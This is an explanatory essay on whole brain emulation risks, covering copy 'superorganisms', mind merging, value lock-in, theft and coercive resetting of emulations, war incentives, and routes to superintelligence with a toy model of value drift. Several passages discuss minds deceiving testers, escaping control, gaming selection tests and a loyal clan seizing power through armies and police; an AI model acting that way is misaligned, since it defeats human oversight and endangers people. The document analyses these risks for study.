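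The PhilPapers surveys asked professional philosophers about a related case, a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy from new matter elsewhere. The 2020 survey also asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation.

| Case and respondents | Survival | Death | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter, 2009, selected departments | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Teletransporter, 2020, comparable departments | 36% | 34% | 30% |
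| Teletransporter, 2020, all respondents | 35% | 40% | 25% |
| Emulation, 2020, all respondents | 28% | 54% | 18% |

The first two rows include people who skipped the question under "other", while the last two leave them out, so only rows within each pair are directly comparable. Opinion on the teletransporter hardly changed in 11 years. Philosophers were more pessimistic about emulation than about the teletransporter, though those who thought they would survive one tended to think they would survive the other.

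None of these questions covers a copy whose sibling lives on, as Shulman acknowledged when he cited the 2009 figures. Philosophers may also be unlike other people. But Shulman's argument doesn't depend on most people accepting deletion, because a single willing founder could have a billion copies. The scan destroys the brain, so many people who think it would kill them will refuse. The volunteers should therefore include an unusually high share of people who regard a copy as themselves.

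Others might accept deletion without believing they survive it. Shulman suggests that a soldier willing to die for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. Founders who care only about their own future might also want to train their descendants to be less selfish. Suppose A will be copied into B and C and cares equally about both. If B can give up one hour of life so that C gains three, A wants B to do it, because together they gain two hours. But B will refuse if it cares only about itself. A therefore has a reason, before the copying, to make B and C care about each other.

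A copy that agreed to deletion in the morning could change its mind by the afternoon, just as people often revise their plans for their own deaths. An operator could delete it anyway, and many might. But unwilling copies have reasons to deceive their testers and to escape, so forced deletion would give operators short-lived workers without the loyalty that makes a superorganism dangerous.

### Hanson's reply

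Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011). He granted that creatures with shared values coordinate better, but doubted that the improvement is large, and thought that the drawbacks of sharing values might outweigh the benefits.

Hanson started by observing that, in nature and history, values agree more closely within one brain than within a family, and more closely within a small team than within a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to local conditions, their values can change too. Shulman seems to picture values as a small file that every part of the system can share with little effort. Hanson replied that values may be mixed up with the rest of a mind, in which case finding and removing differences could take a lot of work.

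Hanson's most specific objection is about innovation. If a superorganism keeps one master copy and resets everyone to it, workers lose what they have learned on the job. If it lets copies specialise, it may have no easy way to combine their skills in one mind again. The copy with the best average performance could be much worse at each task than a specialist. Hanson also doubted that testers could make people much more loyal without making them less mentally agile, since genes and culture have been fitting human minds to loyal teams for a very long time.

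Finally, he thought that ordinary contracts could deliver most of the gains. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to live. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from other clans, and applying the same rules among copies of one person would take little extra effort. He concluded that emulations might, at most, form somewhat larger organisations than people do.

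A superorganism could keep more than one master copy. It could save a lawyer, an engineer and a thousand other specialists, all descended from one founder, and test each saved state's loyalty after every round of training. The storage and testing required would depend on the number of specialisms, not on how many copies each specialist had. The superorganism would still learn more slowly than an organisation that let every worker adapt freely.

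A superorganism also needs much less agreement than Hanson supposed. Its members must rank the group's needs, as its leaders state them, above their own lives, but they can disagree about everything else. One commenter on *Shulman On Superorgs* noted that a clan of psychopaths, by contrast, would share its values and gain nothing from it. Two copies who both think "I must survive" share an outlook that makes them enemies if there is hardware for only one of them.

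Contracts are a weaker substitute when the stakes are highest. An emulation that wants to live has a strong reason to break its contract just before deletion, so somebody has to enforce it. Courts and police can enforce the contracts of lawyers and programmers, but no higher force can enforce those of the police. Hanson is probably right that the ordinary economy could manage with contracts and a general willingness to be deleted. Shulman's argument is stronger for armies, police and conspiracies, where members must trust one another without a court. A clan that controlled these groups could take power without running the whole economy.

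### Merging copies back together

*Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) proposes connecting two brains so that each can use the other's knowledge, as the two halves of one brain do through 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. This might solve the problem Hanson raises about specialists. For emulations this would be a software problem, because connecting a neuron in one emulated brain to a neuron in another might be no different from connecting two neurons in the same brain.

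An economist merged with a physicist could notice a link between their fields that neither would have thought to ask the other about. Merging would also reduce the temptation in any large group to free-ride, or let others do the work, because the members would no longer have separate interests.

But the connected brains would first have to learn what each other's signals mean. For a biological brain joined to an artificial extension, Sotala and Valpola expect this to take at least days and more likely months or years. An emulation running much faster than a biological brain could learn this in less time.

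Copies of one founder might have a shortcut, since their brains were identical until they separated. Suppose a synapse had strength *w* at the save, and has strength *b* in one copy and *c* in the other. The simplest merger adds both changes:

merged strength = *w* + (*b* − *w*) + (*c* − *w*)

If *w* was 10 and the copies now have 12 and 9, the merged synapse gets 11. But if both copies learned the same lesson and raised the strength to 12, the merged synapse gets 14, and the merged mind has overlearned the lesson. Changes that two copies made for unrelated reasons could also interfere with each other if they affected the same synapses.

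Even a successful merger would create a mind that nobody had tested. Sotala and Valpola warn that merging could produce entirely new preferences, even if the minds shared core values. They describe two minds that merge to promote communism, then discover that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy might also build a flawed mind to join a rival group and damage it. A superorganism that merged its specialists would therefore keep more of what they had learned, but its motives would be less certain to remain stable. It would have to test each merged mind from the beginning.

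Sotala and Valpola expect competition to favor minds that are willing to merge, much as Shulman expects it to favor minds that accept deletion. If willingness to merge made workers even slightly more productive, most minds could end up caring little about preserving their own identities. People who wanted to remain distinct individuals might become rare even if nobody forced them to merge.

### Locking values in

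A superorganism that won control could try to keep it forever. *What is lock-in* cites the physicist Jess Riedel, who considers values locked in when a singleton run by artificial general intelligence (AGI) holds them and they do not change. AGI usually means AI that can match people at nearly all mental work. Riedel calls the lock-in global if it covers all life originating on Earth.

In 2021, Holden Karnofsky, who wrote *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and lacked an in-depth technical report. *AGI and lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) gives a fuller argument. It claims that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any set of values, and to build institutions that would competently pursue those values for at least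 millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

Digital information could be preserved for a very long time because damaged copies can be replaced from intact ones. Suppose each copy of a file has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in a given year, and a caretaker keeps ten copies and replaces any damaged ones annually. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all ten in the same year is 1 in 10³⁰. Over a trillion years, the risk is about 1 in 10¹⁸. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a war or a bug in the software that checks the copies could ruin all ten at once.

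Later generations have disagreed about the meaning of every written constitution, and emulations would help with this problem. A regime could save an emulation of its founder and, a thousand years later, start a fresh copy to settle a dispute. The copy would still have the founder's values but know nothing about the world in which the dispute arose. It would have to learn a great deal before it could judge the case, and what it learned might change its mind. The regime could keep resetting the copy and trying different explanations until it gave the answer the regime wanted.

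## Security analysis: stolen copies, hacked emulations and incentives for war

A regime can reset its founder's copy at will because it owns the computer. Anyone who broke into that computer could do the same, or steal the copy. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that the risk of catastrophe depends largely on the order of research achievements and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Peter Eckersley worked on encryption at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group.

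### The dangers and the pace of change

Peter Eckersley listed his worries in an interview with Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which published its notes as *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). A sociopath might gain power by becoming an emulation. Groups of emulations that feared one another might attack first, and the fighting might escalate. Selection might favour emulations that were aggressive or did nothing but work. It might also favour those that copied themselves as often as possible, and these could end up owning everything without violence.

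The security risks of emulation all get worse as hardware gets faster and cheaper. Today, a billionaire who leads badly usually fails, because organisations need managing. Eckersley pointed out that copies of one emulation share a goal and need much less managing, so a thousand times the resources could give a thousand times the capacity. But a sociopath with 1% of the world's AI chips at the end of 2026 could run only about 20 copies, and other people would have time to notice what those copies were like. Selection would also be slow, because a small population running at human speed would go through few rounds of copying and deletion in a year.

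Eckersley and Sandberg therefore think emulation would broadly be safer if it came sooner, while processors are slow and there is less spare hardware. But governments would then have less time to prepare laws and treaties.

They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then exist at the start. If thousands of scans were already stored when the neuroscience was ready, no single founder would get a long head start. This partly conflicts with their first recommendation, since hardware would accumulate while the scans were in storage. It also requires cheap scanning, and somebody could steal a stored scan years before anyone could run it.

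### Why a lead invites attack

Suppose two rival states each hold half of something worth 100. The state that is behind in emulation has an even chance of winning a war now. The winner takes everything, but each side loses 30 by fighting, so attacking is worth 50 − 30 = 20 on average. If the state waits, its rival has a probability *p* of pulling far enough ahead to disarm it and leave it with nothing. Otherwise it keeps its 50. Waiting is worth 50(1 − *p*) on average, so attacking looks better once *p* is above 60%.

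Running emulations faster raises *p*. With a six-month lead, each of the leader's copies can do a year of work at twice human speed, or five years at ten times human speed, before the rival has any emulations. Sandberg (2019), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, warns that speed-ups can widen inequalities between agents and reduce safety when they compete, and that fast decisions may rest on little data. Human leaders might also be too slow to negotiate with fast emulations.

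Emulation could also reduce an attacker's losses from war. Bombs destroy much of what an invader wants, but malicious software could erase a population of emulations and leave their computers intact, ready to run the attacker's own copies. If this cut the losses from war from 30 to 10, attacking would look better once *p* was above 20%. Shulman's superorganisms, which don't fear deletion, might consider the losses even lower.

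Emulations could also be attacked physically. Scientific American points out that a few big bombs could wipe them all out if they lived in a few megacities, as Hanson imagines. Backups stored elsewhere would save the emulated people, but they couldn't retaliate until someone found chips to run them on. A cautious state would therefore want hidden spare computers as well as hidden backups, and its rivals might reasonably mistake these for preparations to attack.

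States may neglect defence even when the danger is obvious. *Would a 'Cyber Warrior' Protect Us?* presents two game-theoretic models of states that can either secure their own systems or prepare to attack those of others. In both, at least one state prefers to prepare attacks, under a range of assumptions about military aggressiveness and technical skill. The models concern ordinary computers. With emulations, a successful attack would gain more, but a state that left a flaw unfixed in its own machines could lose its whole emulated workforce, so it isn't clear whether states would become more or less inclined to neglect defence.

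### What a thief could take

A thief who copies an emulation's file gets a trained worker without spending the billions of dollars that the scan cost or the decades that the founder took to learn, and the owner may not notice the theft. Sending the 2-petabyte file over a connection of 10 gigabits a second would take about 19 days, and an alert owner should spot that. But someone inside the building could copy it onto a hundred 20-terabyte hard drives and take them away in a van.

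Running a stolen emulation would cost about $40,000 an hour, so the first thieves who could use one would be states and very large companies. Others could steal a file and wait for prices to fall.

A thief might also steal computing power. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation is comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in processor time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if processor time is easy to steal. This is because stealing it would let a clan grow much faster. A clan that starts with 20 copies and can afford to double its hardware every 18 months would take ten years to grow a hundredfold. If its copies could instead break into data centres and double their number every fortnight, the same growth would take 13 weeks, and the clan would then occupy every AI chip in the world, according to the 2026 forecast.

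People already steal processor time. *Hijacking Computers for Cryptocurrency Mining*, by the security expert Schneier, points to research on websites that make visitors' browsers mine cryptocurrency, typically without the visitors' knowledge. Mining suits this theft because each computer can work alone, whereas the chips running an emulation have to exchange signals for every millisecond or so of brain time. If each exchange took 50 milliseconds over the internet, the emulation would run at a fiftieth of human speed at best. A clan would therefore have to seize whole data centres, and their owners could cut the power.

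### Open or closed development

Eckersley and Sandberg think open development is safer if the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. Publishing the methods and software would let many groups build emulations at about the same time, which would make a dangerous lead less likely. Outsiders could also look for mistakes in the code. Nobody would have to publish the brain files.

One of their scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins". If computer security is that weak, openness may be more dangerous, because anyone who stole a brain file and computing time would already have the software to run it. Herbert Lin, a computer scientist at the US National Research Council, similarly said of ordinary networks in Benton Institute's *Should We Fire the First Shot in a Cyberwar?* that offence beats defence in most cases, given enough time. Time would favour someone who stole a brain file,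 since it might stay valuable for decades.

In that scenario, however, a skilled attacker who could steal a brain file from a laboratory could probably steal its secret software too. Closed development would still keep the software from less capable thieves, which matters if there are thousands of them and only a few states that can break into any system. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour open research and open-source software, because they see some arguments that emulation computers could be kept secure.

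Openness poses another risk that better security would not remove. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers must produce partial brain emulations before whole ones, and that the partial ones would give AI developers dangerous new capabilities. One participant in the post's discussion objects to neuroscience that erodes the "security-through-obscurity" now protecting the brain's methods. If that is right, publishing research could do harm years before there was any emulation to steal.

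### Computer security in 2026

During 2026, AI made software flaws much easier to find, and the number publicly recorded rose steeply. AI systems reported flaws faster than developers fixed them. Attacks by people using AI also became more common, although most were familiar kinds carried out faster and more cheaply.

This is worse than two think tanks had hoped a year earlier. CNAS (2025) judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance, but warned that this might not last, partly because the most capable AI was becoming more expensive to run. That could favour rich attackers who choose a few valuable targets. CSET's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argued that AI could help defenders more than attackers if defenders kept up with the faster discovery of flaws, but in 2026 they were falling behind.

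A long list of known software flaws is weak evidence that attackers always win. The flaws existed before anyone found them, and each repair removes one permanently. If developers fix all the known flaws, software could become safer than it was before AI began searching it.

An emulation also would not have to run on ordinary software. Its program would repeat a few calculations for every neuron and synapse, which makes it far simpler than a web browser and easier to prove mathematically that it works as specified. The owner could also disconnect the emulation from the internet, but one that worked as a lawyer, for example, would be of little use without email. Even a simple program would still depend on 20,000 chips, the network between them, and the technicians who maintain both. A brain file worth billions is also the kind of target that CNAS expects rich attackers to choose.

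Eckersley said in 2015 that engineers could build computers encrypted at every level, but that nobody did because such machines are less convenient to work with. *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* adds that attackers have broken many kinds of secure hardware. It suggests using open designs from several manufacturers, along with inspection and shielding, which might stop all but the most dedicated attackers.

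The attacker might be an AI. In a forum thread on the paper, *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, one participant expected that a highly competent AI would find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulation. AI has become better at finding security flaws, so this is more plausible than it was when Eckersley and Sandberg wrote. But defenders will also use AI to check their systems, and human emulation is far enough away that the balance between attack and defence in 2026 is a poor guide to the balance when it arrives.

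### When a stolen worker refuses

Unlike ordinary software, which works for whoever runs it, a stolen emulation can refuse, do deliberately bad work or try to warn somebody. A copy of a loyal founder might be nearly worthless to a thief who could only ask it once.

A thief can reset a stolen copy and try again each time it refuses a request. *Secure homes for digital people* describes an attacker who saves a snapshot of a person and tries a billion different inputs until one gets the desired response. Far fewer attempts might be enough. If each new approach had an independent 1% chance of success, 300 attempts would give a 95% chance that at least one worked. If each attempt took an hour, at $40,000 an hour, all 300 would cost $12 million, which is very little compared with the cost of the scan. The thief could then save the copy at the moment it agreed and start all later copies from that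 point.

The attempts might not be independent, because someone who would never betray a friend might refuse all 300 times for the same reason. But the thief controls everything the emulation sees and hears, and can let it believe it is still at home, working for its usual employer.

A thief would find secrets easiest to get from a stolen copy, because one careless answer is enough and the thief can then delete the copy. Routine work would be harder to get, and skilled work harder still, since a resentful programmer can hide mistakes that take months to find. Hanson also points out that threats seem to help only with routine labour. The thief could give the same job to two copies and compare the results, but two copies of one person might think of the same trick.

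An enemy could also use a stolen copy of the other side's leader to rehearse negotiations, or test arguments on a copied guard to find one that would persuade a whole army of the guard's copies to switch sides. If copies cared about one another, the thief could demand a ransom from the rest of the clan. Even copies that accepted deletion might pay to stop another copy from being tortured.

Resetting a stolen emulation erases its memory of an attempt, but the attempt still happened. If emulations are conscious, 300 one-hour attempts under torture are 300 hours of torture, even though the copy that finally gives in believes it was asked only once. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* treats it as an open question whether an emulation could ethically volunteer for painful experiments if the suffering copy would be deleted and replaced with a backup, but a stolen copy has not volunteered.

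### Locks that the owner cannot open

*Secure homes for digital people* also proposes a defence that would enclose the emulation in a virtual home the emulation controls, then scramble the whole program so that anyone can run it but nobody can read or alter the mind inside. With current methods, this would slow the program about ten billion times, so one second of thought would take more than 300 years. The author thinks better methods might reduce the slowdown to a factor of two, but that factors of 10 or 10,000 are also quite plausible. Even a factor of two would raise the present price of a copy to $80,000 an hour.

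Scrambling alone does not prevent resets, because an ordinary computer can always run the same scrambled program again from an earlier point. The proposal therefore adds a small tamper-resistant device that contains a secret key and a counter:

1. Whoever wants to send the emulation a message first gives it to the device.
2. The device signs the message together with the current count, then increases the count by one.
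3. The emulation's program checks the signature and refuses to continue unless the count is the one it expects next.

If a thief restores yesterday's copy, that copy expects yesterday's count, which the device will never sign again. Making a legitimate second copy requires the emulation to agree and to link the copy to another trusted device.

The scheme does not help anyone whose unprotected file has already leaked, and someone might still talk the emulation into revealing its own code. It also makes legitimate backups much less useful, because after an accident a friend could restore an old copy only by replaying every signed message the emulation had received since the save. The people who would have to pay for the protection are often those who profit from resets, such as an employer who restarts a rested worker every hour. The author expects that most digital people will never have this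 protection and hopes they will be safe for other reasons.

Those other reasons would have to include law. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) argues that the vulnerability of emulated minds is more a matter of designing institutions than of individual ethics. A commenter on the online post *A world of competing human emulations…* doubts that such institutions would last, arguing that governments respect people's rights partly because people can rise up, which emulations on private servers could not do.

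## Thought experiments: how an emulated person could lead to a superintelligence

An emulation of an ordinary scientist would be an ordinary scientist, but it might become a superintelligence or build one. The arguments for both possibilities rest on thought experiments and simple arithmetic.

*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), explains why emulation alone would not be enough to produce a superintelligence. Chalmers calls a method of making minds extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent minds. Programming is extendible, and so is machine learning, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Emulation isn't obviously extendible, because once a copy of a brain is accurate, making it more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Chalmers compares this to ordinary reproduction, where having better sex doesn't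 lead to more gifted babies.

Some further step is therefore needed. Operators could run the emulation faster or edit its brain, or emulated researchers could design a different kind of mind. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes a speed superintelligence, which does what a person does but much faster, from a quality superintelligence, which can do things that people can't. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, Bostrom thinks either could eventually produce the other. If so, an emulation that was only faster than a person could eventually lead to a quality superintelligence.

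### Running faster

Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and emulated engineers do all the work behind each doubling. The first doubling takes them two years. They then move to the new machines, where two years of work fit into one calendar year. The next doubling takes six months, the one after that three months, and so on. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and traces the argument to a 1985 article by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher. After *n* doublings, the time elapsed in years is

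4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ)

The engineers become 1,024 times faster after ten doublings, which take just under four years. Under the formula, they could reach any speed before the fourth year ends, though Chalmers notes that physics would impose a limit.

The time factories need to build the computers, which Sotala mentions as a possible bottleneck, would limit the speedup much sooner. If one of the two years between doublings goes on design and the other on construction, only the design year shrinks. The gap between doublings then falls towards one year but no lower. Growth is steady rather than explosive, with ten doublings taking about 12 years instead of the 20 they would take without emulations.

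The argument also assumes that each new generation of chips runs a single mind faster. But memory and the links between chips limit how much an emulation can be sped up, and both have improved much more slowly than peak computing speed.

### The view from inside and outside

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, asks who would notice a speed explosion. In his thought experiment, the owner of a virtual world full of emulations speeds up the inhabitants and their surroundings by the same factor. Nothing changes for the inhabitants, except that the outside world seems to slow down. To people outside, events in the virtual world become too fast to follow. They could record these events and replay them slowly, but if the emulations ran at 1,000 times human speed, one day's recording would take nearly three years to watch. With enough further speedup, their instruments would be too slow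 even to record. Hutter suspects that outsiders could then measure little more than statistical properties, and would no longer connect what they saw with intelligence.

Speed is also not the same as intelligence. Hutter points out that people aren't faster than dogs, but they are more intelligent. A sped-up mind has more time to think about each observation, which should improve its decisions, but it also gets fewer observations per hour of thought. A biologist running at 100 times human speed would experience a 100-day wait for a cell culture that takes a day to grow. She could plan the next experiment more carefully, but she couldn't get the result any sooner. A mathematician would lose much less, because mathematicians rarely have to wait for physical processes.

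Whether outsiders are in danger depends partly on where the extra computing power comes from. In what Hutter calls an inward explosion, the emulations turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers, and outsiders can watch from a safe distance. In an outward explosion, they turn more and more matter into computers and compete with outsiders for it. Computing power currently grows in both ways.

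Hutter also considers whether intelligence has a ceiling. In noughts and crosses it does, since nobody can play better than a perfect strategy. He and a colleague defined a general measure that scores any agent between zero and one by how well it can be expected to achieve goals across all environments, giving more weight to simpler ones. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score, but no computer could run it. Hutter doubts that people are already close to the top of the scale, though he can't rule it out. If they are, a very fast emulation would be about as capable as a mind can be.

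### Improving a brain by trial and error

Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. Operators could try to improve an emulation in a similar way, by extending the mass trials that Shulman proposed. In each round they would make, say, 100 copies with slight random changes and keep only the one that did best on tests of general ability. They would continue until the winner was clever enough to take over the search and improve itself deliberately. An intelligence explosion could then begin even if nobody understood why the earlier changes had worked.

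The operators would select only for ability, but their edits would also change other traits, because the brain doesn't keep values separate from abilities. For example, an edit might make an emulation more persistent by making setbacks hurt less, and this might also dull its sympathy for other people who suffer setbacks. The operators would see the added persistence in the test scores, but they wouldn't see the loss of sympathy.

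Selection could also favour some values directly. A copy that cares intensely about winning will try harder on the tests than one that cares more about its friends. Hutter similarly expects that in any competitive society of software minds, those that most want computing resources would spread. In a laboratory, the operators decide which copies survive, so they could avoid this pressure, but only if they designed their tests with that in mind.

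### A toy model of value drift

The following toy model shows how ability and values might change together. Its numbers are not measurements of anything.

Suppose random edits to an emulation change its ability with a standard deviation of *a*, and change one of its values, such as concern for strangers, with a standard deviation of *d*. The most able of 100 variants is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. If the average variant is as able as its parent, each round of selecting the most able variant adds about 2.5*a*. If *a* is equivalent to one IQ point, ten rounds add about 25 points.

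If an edit's effect on ability is unrelated to its effect on concern for strangers, that concern takes a random step each round. Some steps cancel out, so after *k* rounds the typical distance from the founder is *d* × √*k*. But if the two effects have a correlation of *r*, selection pushes concern in the same direction each round, by an average of 2.5*rd*. The table uses a correlation of 0.1, which is too weak to detect reliably among 100 variants.

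| Rounds | Ability gained | Typical drift by chance | Average drift from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5*a* | *d* | 0.25*d* |
| 10 | 25*a* | 3.2*d* | 2.5*d* |
| 16 | 40*a* | 4*d* | 4*d* |
| 100 | 250*a* | 10*d* | 25*d* |

Chance matters more at first, but selection overtakes it after 16 rounds.

Making smaller edits reduces the drift by chance but not the drift from selection. If the edits are a quarter as large, the operators need four times as many rounds to gain the same ability, and the drift by chance is halved. The drift from selection stays the same because it depends on the total gain in ability, not on how many rounds it takes. Testing more variants per round doesn't reduce it either.

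The operators could test values as well as ability, for example by picking the ten most capable variants in each round and keeping the one whose values had changed least. This would reduce the gain in ability by about 30%, since the top ten average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. It would work well for a single value, but a person has many, and none of the ten is likely to be close to the parent in all of them. A more capable variant may also be better at working out which answers the testers want.

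The total time depends on the length of the tests and the speed-up. If each round includes a one-year test, ten rounds take two years at 5 times human speed, which would give people outside more than two months to examine each round. At 1,000 times human speed, ten rounds take under four days, or less than nine hours per round. At present prices, the slower version would cost about $70 billion, because running 100 copies, each on 20,000 chips, costs a total of $4 million an hour.

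### Slowing down or stopping early

The operators might limit the drift by leaving long gaps between rounds. Each winner could spend ten years studying how its brain had changed, and might work out how to separate changes in ability from changes in values. Over ten rounds, this would add 100 years of the emulations' time. The whole process would then take 22 calendar years at 5 times human speed, or about 40 days at 1,000 times.

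A winner who learns to prevent further drift has already drifted, and it may want to preserve its present values rather than restore the founder's. After ten rounds of the toy model, both kinds of drift combined would leave those values about 4*d* from the founder's. The operators would still have the original saved state, so they could start an unedited copy of the founder and ask it to question the winner, although a winner much cleverer than the founder might deceive the copy.

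The operators could instead stop early, when the winner was somewhat more capable than the best human researchers, and then ask it to help design safe AI from scratch. Participants in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* discussed a similar stopping rule for AI that people evolve on computers. One thought that developers who selected for tested ability would have a good idea of how capable the system was and would be unlikely to overshoot by accident. Another feared that the tests would be too vague to detect when it had become dangerous. With emulations, small edits should make a sudden leap within one round unlikely, but a series of fast rounds could still overshoot before anyone outside had read the results.

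Both precautions reduce speed or ability, so a rival who skipped them would gain an advantage. They would work best if one organisation controlled the technology or if everyone able to use it accepted the same rules.

An edited emulation starts out with human values and could lose only some of them. The resulting future might be much worse than people hoped for but better than extinction. The emulation could also keep the human capacity for cruelty and have far more power to act on it.

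### Why brains are hard to improve

In the toy model, the average edit does no harm, but most random changes to a real brain would probably damage it. If the average variant is 2*a* less able than its parent, the gain per round falls from 2.5*a* to 0.5*a*. If it is 3*a* less able, the best of 100 variants is usually worse than the parent, and the search would need many more copies to make progress.

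Brains tolerate some kinds of damage well. A participant in *Superintelligence 22*, from the same reading group, argues that this robustness would help little, because evolution prepared brains for problems animals meet, such as ageing and injury, while software would allow changes no animal has experienced. The participant adds that one or two pills, or a very small tumour, might have been enough to change Gandhi's mind about pacifism.

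If the brain is as tangled as Salamon's "spaghetti code", an edit that helped memory might disturb sleep or mood. Adding neurons is a more obvious way to try to make an emulation smarter. Sotala notes that brain size seems to correlate with intelligence among rats, among humans and across species. But somebody would have to decide how to connect the new neurons, and the enlarged brain would need time to learn to use them.

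A search that proceeds by small improvements can also get stuck at a mind that any small change would make worse, even though much better minds are possible. Chalmers thinks this is unlikely because a mind could change in so many directions. He adds that designers can jump to a promising design some distance away. The second reply works better for AI than for emulations, because designers have to understand a design to jump to it, and trial and error is attractive for brains because nobody understands them well enough to do that.

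Gains could also diminish. Chalmers gives the example of a 10% improvement that leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Even if this continued forever, the total gain would be only about 21%.

Measuring ability also takes time. In the discussion of evolved AI, one participant thought that an hour in a carefully designed environment might reveal a human's fitness about as well as nature does. A test that short might identify quick thinkers, but it wouldn't show whether somebody could finish a difficult research project or would become paranoid after eight months. Sotala accepts that some modifications could have unseen long-term effects and suggests testing each copy for a long time, but longer tests slow the search.

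Each failed variant might also be a damaged person. Ten rounds of one-year tests, with 100 variants in each round, add up to 1,000 years of experience, and the operators delete 990 of the 1,000 people involved. Some would have spent that year confused, terrified or in pain. The founder might have consented to all this beforehand, though someone willing to do so might be a worrying choice of founder. A variant with different values might not consider itself bound by that consent.

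### Starting with a good person

Bostrom uses the term "augmentation" for making an already well-motivated mind more intelligent. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (6)* (Danaher, 2014) compares it with the other methods in Bostrom's book for giving a superintelligence acceptable motives. Programmers could write the motives down directly, as Isaac Asimov did for his fictional robots, but every rule seems to have disastrous exceptions. They could give the system very limited ambitions, such as answering questions. Or they could give it a procedure for working out what people would want on careful reflection. These methods all try to put good motives into a machine that lacks them, whereas augmentation starts with a human being, who already has some.

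Augmentation becomes more appealing if the other methods of selecting motives prove too difficult. But people may not have much choice about whether to use it, because it is the only method available if emulation is the only route to superintelligence, and it is unavailable if superintelligence comes through AI built from scratch.

Danaher thinks augmentation is far from satisfactory. Augmenting a Florence Nightingale might be wonderful, but augmenting a Hitler might be nightmarish, and smaller flaws could grow with each improvement. Even a benevolent person could change while becoming superintelligent and might, for instance, come to believe that bringing people into existence is wrong and decide that human extinction would be best.

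In that last example, unlike the drift in the toy model, the edits have left the person's concern for others intact, and the person has reasoned from it to an appalling conclusion. Tests that compared a variant's basic values with the founder's might therefore find no difference. Ordinary people often reject an argument because its conclusion is monstrous, and an edit that made someone more consistent might remove that protection.

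The book also considers adjusting an emulation's motives with the digital equivalent of drugs. *Superintelligence 22* doubts that this would be precise enough. A drug might make someone calmer or kinder, but it is hard to imagine one that corrects a slightly mistaken idea of human happiness. Scientists who could make such a drug would probably understand values well enough to specify them for an AI, and would no longer need the emulation.

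An emulation that can edit itself might also do so for bad reasons. Sotala describes one that wants to stop grieving over its friends' deaths, so it gives itself the delusion that they are still alive, after which it might not want to be cured.

Some sceptics would rather start with AI than with an emulation. Sotala observes that developers can design an AI to be easy to understand and modify, whereas nobody designed the brain to be either. A participant in *Superintelligence 14* argues that an engineered AI that has had years of testing could be safer to augment, because people can trace where its values and safeguards come from, which they cannot do with an emulation.

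The first half of this case has held up well. Developers have improved AI enormously since 2010 by changing its training and giving it more computing power, as Chalmers's idea of an extendible method would suggest. The second half is weaker, because the most capable AI systems today are large neural networks that acquire their behaviour in training, and their developers can't simply read off their values either. Developers can, however, retrain a system from scratch on different data, while nobody can redo a founder's childhood.

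### Emulated researchers who improve emulation

The remaining route doesn't require anyone to alter an emulated brain. In *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, Shulman (2008) considers the moment when running an emulated engineer first costs less than hiring a human one. A project that reaches this point can copy its best engineers and have the copies improve the emulation software. Each improvement lets the same chips run more copies, which can then improve the software further.

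He describes the process with three quantities. *S* is the stock of knowledge, measured in researcher-years of work on emulation. *H* is the amount of hardware, and *E* is the number of emulated researchers that each unit of hardware can run. Knowledge then grows at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = *H* × *E*

*E* rises as knowledge accumulates, so the outcome depends on how quickly it rises. Suppose the project has used 20,000 researcher-years to get this far and can now run 400,000 copies at human speed, which would take about 200 times the chips forecast for the end of 2026. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency would take under two assumptions.

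| Doubling | If efficiency rises in proportion to knowledge | If it rises with the square root of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13 days | 5 weeks |
| Third | 13 days | 21 weeks |
| Fifth | 13 days | 19 months |
| Tenth | 13 days | 51 years |

If efficiency rose faster than knowledge, each doubling would take less time than the one before. The amount of hardware matters just as much. With 2,000 copies, the first doubling would take about seven years even in the optimistic column. Shulman therefore thinks that an explosion requires a large stock of hardware, which the project might get from its government or buy with income from its emulations' work.

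Faithful emulations would soon reach another limit, because every copy has to store the founder's synapses. If better software can fit only about ten times as many copies onto the same chips, the number of copies could double only a little over three times. After that, the researchers would need more chips or would have to discard more of what makes the copy a particular person. Hutter also finds an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware implausible, even with better algorithms.

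Hanson disputed the economics in comments on Shulman's essay. Suppose a copy costs $50 an hour to run and could earn $200 elsewhere. Keeping it for research really costs the project the $200 it gives up, which is what any outsider would pay to hire the same copy. Being good at making emulations would then give the project no special advantage in making cheaper ones. Shulman answered that the project may prefer not to sell, since selling risks giving away the secret. His answer is convincing while the secret lasts, but once rivals have emulations too, Hanson's argument applies to all of them.

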